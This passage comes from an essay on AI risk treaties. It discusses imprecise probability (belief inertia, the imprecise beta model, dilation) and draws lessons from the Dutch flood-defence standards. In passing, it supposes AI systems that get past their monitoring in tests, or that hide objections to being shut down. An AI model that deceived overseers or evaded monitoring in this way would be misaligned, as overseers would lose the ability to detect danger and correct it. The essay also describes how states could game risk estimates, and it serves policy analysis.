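A more cautious panel might decide that it knows nothing and allow every prior probability of catastrophe from 0 to 100%. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if no catastrophe is coming would then move a member at 50% down to 0.1%, but a member at 99.9% only to 50%, and a member at 99.9999% only to 99.9%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general argument. Members at exactly 0 and 100% never move, and between them the updated probability changes smoothly with the prior, so the updated set still contains every value from 0 to 100%, however strong the evidence is.

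Philosophers call this belief inertia. It would prevent a party from ever complying with a limit on its upper probability, whatever the party did. The party could run a thousand tests and fix every fault they revealed, and its upper probability would still be 100%.

Peter Walley was not troubled by this. He thought that a set allowing everything was a trivial model, suitable for complete ignorance and little else, and that sets which allow almost everything can still learn. His best-known example is the imprecise beta model, which applies to repeated trials with a fixed but unknown chance of some event. Each member of the set behaves as if it had already seen s imaginary trials, with the event occurring in a share t of them. After N real trials with m events, that member's probability of an event in the next trial is

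(m + s × t) / (N + s)

All members have the same s, but t can be anything between 0 and 1. Before any trials, the range therefore runs from 0 to 100%, as it does for the panel that never learns. After N trials without an event, the upper probability is

s / (N + s)

With s = 2, it reaches 1% after 198 trials, because 2 / 200 = 0.01. The table shows how much depends on s.

| s | Trials needed to reach 1% with no events | Trials needed with one event |
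|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 199 |
| 2 | 198 | 298 |
| 10 | 990 | 1,090 |

The choice of s limits how stubborn anyone on the panel can be. With s = 2, even the most pessimistic member's initial opinion carries only the weight of two imaginary trials, and a few hundred real ones soon outweigh it. The model excludes a specialist who has thought about the problem for twenty years and would barely react to 198 clean tests. That specialist may be wrong, but the trials are not evidence of it, because the parties ruled out such a view when they chose s, before the first trial.

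Some philosophers see this as a serious difficulty. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that credal sets which include everything the evidence allows generally suffer from inertia. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma, because the ways of escaping inertia seem to let something other than the evidence shape belief. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs doesn't have the problem. Negotiators don't need to settle this debate. They can agree on a value for s, as they do for the limit itself, provided they admit that it is a choice.

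Another remedy is to change the updating rule so that the panel drops members that gave the observed evidence a very low probability. Suppose a dangerous system passes a test 1% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time, and the panel starts with every prior from 0 to 100% that the system is dangerous. If the system passes and the panel drops every member that gave a pass less than a tenth of the highest probability any member gave it, the upper probability of danger falls from 100% to 9.2%. A second, independent pass lowers it to about 0.09%. The parties would have to agree on the cut-off, and a looser one would keep more of the members with high priors.

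The beta model also needs many similar trials. If each trial is a decade and s = 2, one decade without a catastrophe leaves the upper probability at 67%, and it would take 1,980 years without one to reach 1%. The model is more useful for outcomes developers can test repeatedly, such as whether an AI system gets past its monitoring in an agreed test.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range. Suppose the whole panel puts the probability of catastrophe at exactly 0.5% per decade, well under the limit. A laboratory then proposes to test how often AI systems produce statements objecting to being shut down. Some panel members think such statements are a warning sign. Others think a dangerous system would hide its objections, so the absence of such statements is more worrying. The panel can agree only that the chance of a positive result is between 10% and 90% whether or not a catastrophe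 is coming, and the chance may differ between the two cases.

If the result is positive, the highest estimate comes from the member that thinks positive results are most typical of danger:

0.9 × 0.005 / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.995) ≈ 4.3%

The lowest comes from the member with the opposite view:

0.1 × 0.005 / (0.1 × 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 0.06%

If the result is negative, the two members swap places, and the range is again 0.06% to 4.3%. Statisticians call this widening "dilation". A party whose upper probability must stay under 1% would therefore breach the treaty by running the test, whatever the result.

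The effect depends on how little the panel knows about the test. If the panel could narrow both chances to between one third and two thirds, the upper probability after either result would be just under 1%. The parties could narrow them by first calibrating the test on systems they already know to be safe or dangerous.

It also depends on which figure the treaty limits. Take a panel of two experts who both start at 0.5% and hold the two extreme views of the test:

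| Figure reported | Before the test | After either result |
|---|---|---|
| Upper probability | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Simple average, equal weights | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Average, with more weight for the expert who predicted the result better | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The simple average fails because it still weights both experts equally after the test, even though one of them thought the actual result had only about a 10% chance. If the panel also updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the average doesn't move, which seems right for a test whose meaning nobody knows. Parties who limit the mean would therefore have to specify both the starting weights and how to update them.

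### White's objection and the replies

The philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue that imprecise probabilities are a mistake. In his example, you have no idea whether a claim X is true. White writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up.

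Before the toss, your probability of heads was one half. But on seeing "X", you would conclude that the coin had landed heads if you were sure that X is true, and tails if you were sure that X is false. Since your probability for X runs from 0 to 100%, your probability of heads now does too. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up.

White finds this absurd for two reasons. First, seeing a claim you know nothing about shouldn't affect your opinion of a fair coin. Second, you knew in advance that your probability of heads would become the whole range. According to a principle called Reflection, your present opinion should match what you expect to think later, so you should have had the whole range from the start, even though everybody agrees that the right probability for a fair coin is one half.

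James Joyce replies that the range leaves out part of what you believe. A member of the credal set that moves to 90% for heads after seeing "X" would have moved to 10% after seeing "not X", so the two results lead to different sets with the same range. Each member also satisfies Reflection, because its present probability is the weighted average of its possible later ones. In the shutdown test, the member that reaches 4.3% after a positive result gave that result only a 10.4% chance. A negative result would lower it to 0.06%, and the weighted average is the 0.5% it started with.

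Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether changing the updating rule or ruling out the credal sets that dilate could prevent dilation. Like Joyce, they hold that a set of probability functions represents a belief, and that the range for a single claim is only a summary of it. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not unique to imprecise probabilities.

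The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares one person with mixed evidence to a group of people, a comparison that suits a treaty panel well. Each member of the group has an exact probability for X, and all agree that the coin is fair. After the toss they disagree about the probability of heads, though none of them has reasoned badly. If that spread of opinion is acceptable in a group, it is hard to see why it would be irrational in one person with mixed evidence.

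These replies are a convincing defence of the panel's reasoning. But they don't help a party whose treaty compares the upper end of the range with 1%, because that comparison uses the summary Joyce says is incomplete.

### What parties could gain by not learning

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average for somebody with exact probabilities. Dilation undermines this result, though Bradley and Steele have argued that part of it still holds. In the earlier example, continuing AI development gains 20 units and a catastrophe loses 1,000, so continuing is worth 15 units at a risk of 0.5%. After the shutdown test, the worst case for continuing is −23 units, so a party that follows maximin would stop and get nothing. Before the test, that party would therefore give up almost 15 units to prevent it, even though the test is free.

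A treaty that recognises a breach only when the whole range is above the limit would encourage useless research, rather than discourage useful research as the other version does. Under this rule, a party at exactly 1.5% is in breach, but after running the same uninformative test its range would be 0.17% to 12%, and nobody could show a breach any more.

A government may find it easier to change the panel than to produce evidence that lowers its members' estimates. Bringing a member from 25% down to 1% takes evidence that is 33 times more likely if there will be no catastrophe than if there will be one. For a member who shares Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, the evidence would have to be about 990,000 times more likely. Getting such a member replaced would help the government more than years of safety work could.

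A party that fails a review can also blame the method. This excuse is hard to dismiss because it is sometimes true, as a large national review of flood defences shows.

### The Dutch flood standards

About 9 million people in the Netherlands live in areas that could flood. Some 3,500 kilometres of dikes, dunes, dams and storm barriers protect them from the sea and from large rivers and lakes. Dutch law divides these defences into 237 stretches and sets a probability limit for each. According to Omgevingsweb's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, the limit for most stretches is the highest allowed yearly chance that the stretch fails and the land behind it floods badly enough to cause deaths or substantial economic damage.

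The government introduced these limits in 2017 to keep everyone's chance of dying in a flood at or below one in 100,000 per year, with more protection where a flood would do great economic harm. *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023) explains the reasoning. Every stretch must comply by 2050.

Each stretch has two numbers. The binding one is called the lower limit because it marks the lowest permissible level of protection. The other, the signal value, is usually a smaller probability and marks the point at which the manager should start preparing improvements, while the stretch still complies. The most recent changes, in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 8 september 2025 tot wijziging van het Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and include a new stretch, Boltweg, with a lower limit of one in 100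 per year and a signal value of one in 300.

The managers, which are 21 regional water boards and the national water agency Rijkswaterstaat, must assess every stretch at least once every 12 years. An inspectorate, the ILT, checks that they followed the prescribed method. ILT's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023) gives the results of the first round under the new limits, as of 31 December 2022:

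| Category | Meaning | Share of stretches |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Well within the signal value | 3% |
| A | Within the signal value | 25% |
| B | Over the signal value but within the lower limit | 10% |
| C | Over the lower limit | 36% |
| D | Far over the lower limit | 26% |

62% of the stretches failed, but one weak spot is enough to fail a whole stretch, so this doesn't mean that 62% of the dikes need rebuilding. The managers also couldn't yet calculate precise flood probabilities because the software wasn't ready, and the categories show only roughly how far each stretch is from its limit.

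Some of the calculated probabilities were plainly wrong. *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1* (2024), by the Dutch flood-expert network ENW, examined ten stretches of flood defence with calculated flood probabilities above one in ten per year. Across the country, some figures were as high as 100%, yet no primary defence had been breached for decades. A stretch with a 10% chance of flooding each year would have only about a 4% chance of going 30 years without a flood.

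ENW found that the purpose of the assessment explained much of this. Managers began with cautious assumptions and refined them only until they were sure of the category. For a stretch with a limit of one in 3,000, category D begins at one in 100. Once a manager was confident that the stretch belonged in category D, they didn't need to find out whether the true probability was one in 50 or one in two.

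Many of the ten stretches had also passed the previous assessment for the same kinds of failure that now looked so likely. ENW concluded that stricter limits couldn't explain the change, and pointed to the new calculation methods or how managers had used them. A manager would have had good reason to blame the method for a bad result.

The estimated amount of work also changed. Before the new limits took effect, the government expected to strengthen about 1,500 kilometres of flood defences by 2050. After the first round, the estimate rose to nearly 2,000 kilometres, which the ministry attributed mainly to the new assessment tools and the better understanding they gave. A year later, *Opgave- en ontwikkelbehoeftegesprekken* (2025), from the national programme for strengthening flood defences (HWBP), lowered the estimate to about 1,360 kilometres.

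HWBP attributes the fall to how people treat uncertainty. Under the old system, managers had to prove that a dike was safe, so they made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. The new system asks for a realistic probability, which HWBP says expresses what people know about a dike rather than a property of the dike. Many managers had applied the old thinking to the new limits and counted every kilometre they couldn't prove safe as needing work. When experts reviewed the stretches again, they were sure that about 1,070 kilometres needed strengthening. They were unsure about another 680, of which they expected 290 to need it.

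The lower estimate is plausible, but an outsider can't easily check it. It rests on conversations between managers and outside experts, who made no new calculations to test their conclusions, and the notes on each stretch are not public. The programme also had a financial reason to welcome a lower estimate. The earlier one implied costs of around €24 billion by 2050, while the state and the water boards had planned to contribute about €12.6 billion. HWBP says the discussions succeeded because those interests were kept out of them. If an AI panel cut its estimate by a third in this way, outsiders would likewise suspect that such interests had influenced it, even if the new estimate was right.

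Funding also affected the first assessments. A water board could get money to strengthen a dike only if the ILT had confirmed that the assessment followed the rules. HWBP says managers therefore focused on getting this confirmation and often treated the assessment as a compulsory project instead of a way to understand their dikes.

### Freezing the method for each period

An AI treaty could limit these disputes by fixing the whole method at the start of each review period. This would include the panel's membership, how it combines estimates, how it will interpret the results of each planned test, and the value of s if it uses the beta model.

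The parties should still revise the method between periods. Otherwise the limit could stay the same while the science behind it changes, as the krill limit has. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which is recertified every five years, is a better model. Dutch law requires the government to revise the assessment rules at least every 12 years, according to Helpdesk Water's *Bijlage XXXIIA bij de artikelen 12.2b en 12.2c van deze regeling* (2022), a draft of the rules for the second round, which runs until 2035. Twelve years would be far too long for AI, and even two might be too long. A short period reduces the danger of relying on an outdated method but gives the parties more occasions to fight over the next one.

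The schedule should also include the tests. If the treaty requires every party to run the same calibrated tests each year, no party can keep its estimate low by skipping tests that might raise it. The parties could agree not to count an uncalibrated test towards compliance until they know what its results mean. They would still have to publish the results, because a worrying one might be the first sign of a real danger.

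### Separating new knowledge from new conduct

An estimate of flood probability can change because a dike has aged or because engineers have learned more about it. The draft Dutch rules list both physical changes, such as climate change, sinking land and work on the defences, and new knowledge, which changes only the estimate. Policy can also matter, such as how much water the authorities send down each branch of a river. The plan for the second round, published by the information service IPLO, separates continuous monitoring of physical changes from recalculation after new insights.

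AI reviewers could make the same separation by calculating the risk three times. In this invented example, a party has improved its safeguards since the last review, and the panel has also adopted a new method:

| Conduct assessed | Method used | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Last period's | Old | 0.8% |
| Last period's | New | 1.6% |
| This period's | New | 1.2% |

The new method doubled the estimate, and the party's improvements then reduced it by a quarter. If the reviewers published only the first and last figures, the party would seem to have become more dangerous. Publishing the doubled figure as well lets other states see that the party behaved better and that everyone had underestimated the risk.

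The order of the steps affects the size of each part. If the reviewers first applied the old method to the party's new conduct, they would get 0.6%, and the improvement would count as 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4. The treaty should therefore fix the order. It could also have the reviewers use the 0.6% to decide whether the party kept its promise during the period, then give the party a deadline to get from 1.2% to below 1% under the new method. The party would then have to respond to the discovery without being in breach for something nobody knew at the time.

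Reviewers can rerun a computer model on old data, but it is harder to redo an estimate that comes from expert judgement. Specialists can't easily say how they would have judged last year's safeguards with today's knowledge. The parties could ask a second panel to judge both years' safeguards without telling it which came first, though its members would probably recognise the AI systems involved.

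### Duties that do not wait for the estimate

Dutch managers must inspect and maintain their flood defences, and write and practise emergency plans, whatever the latest calculated flood probability. If a stretch is over its limit and permanent strengthening is years away, the manager must still make it as safe as possible with the means available, for example by watching the dike or adding sandbags when the water is high. People living behind a dike therefore get some protection even while engineers disagree about its flood probability.

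States could similarly promise to require laboratories to report serious incidents within a day, keep a tested way of shutting down every large AI system, and protect the systems from theft. Like triggers, these duties can meet all four checks for a reviewable commitment. They also reduce the incentive to manipulate the estimate, because a party that gets it lowered still has to carry them out.

A signal value would reduce the pressure too. Boltweg's signal value is a third of its limit, and the same ratio would give an AI signal value of about 0.33% per decade. A party that exceeded it would have to investigate and prepare extra safeguards, but wouldn't yet be in breach. The dilated range of 0.06% to 4.3% would still include both the signal value and the limit, so a signal value doesn't protect a party from a badly understood test.

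For such cases, the parties could allow a provisional verdict. In the first Dutch round, a manager who couldn't finish an assessment could give one if they could show that the stretch was not in category D. Managers did this for 49 stretches and agreed to reach final verdicts by 2028. HWBP notes that the older system had a separate "no verdict" category, which gave managers time to collect more information when they didn't know what to do. An AI treaty could allow a provisional verdict when a range straddles the limit, with a deadline for the research that would narrow the range and a stricter rule that applies if the deadline is missed.

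The parties would also need to decide who can remove something from the review. The Dutch government dropped one stretch of dike, at Kessel, after residents and local authorities unanimously asked it to. Strengthening the dike would have disrupted the area, nobody expected a flood there to kill anyone, and the likely damage didn't justify the cost. That request came from the people who bore the risk, whereas if a state asked to exempt one of its AI projects, most of the people at risk would live in other countries.
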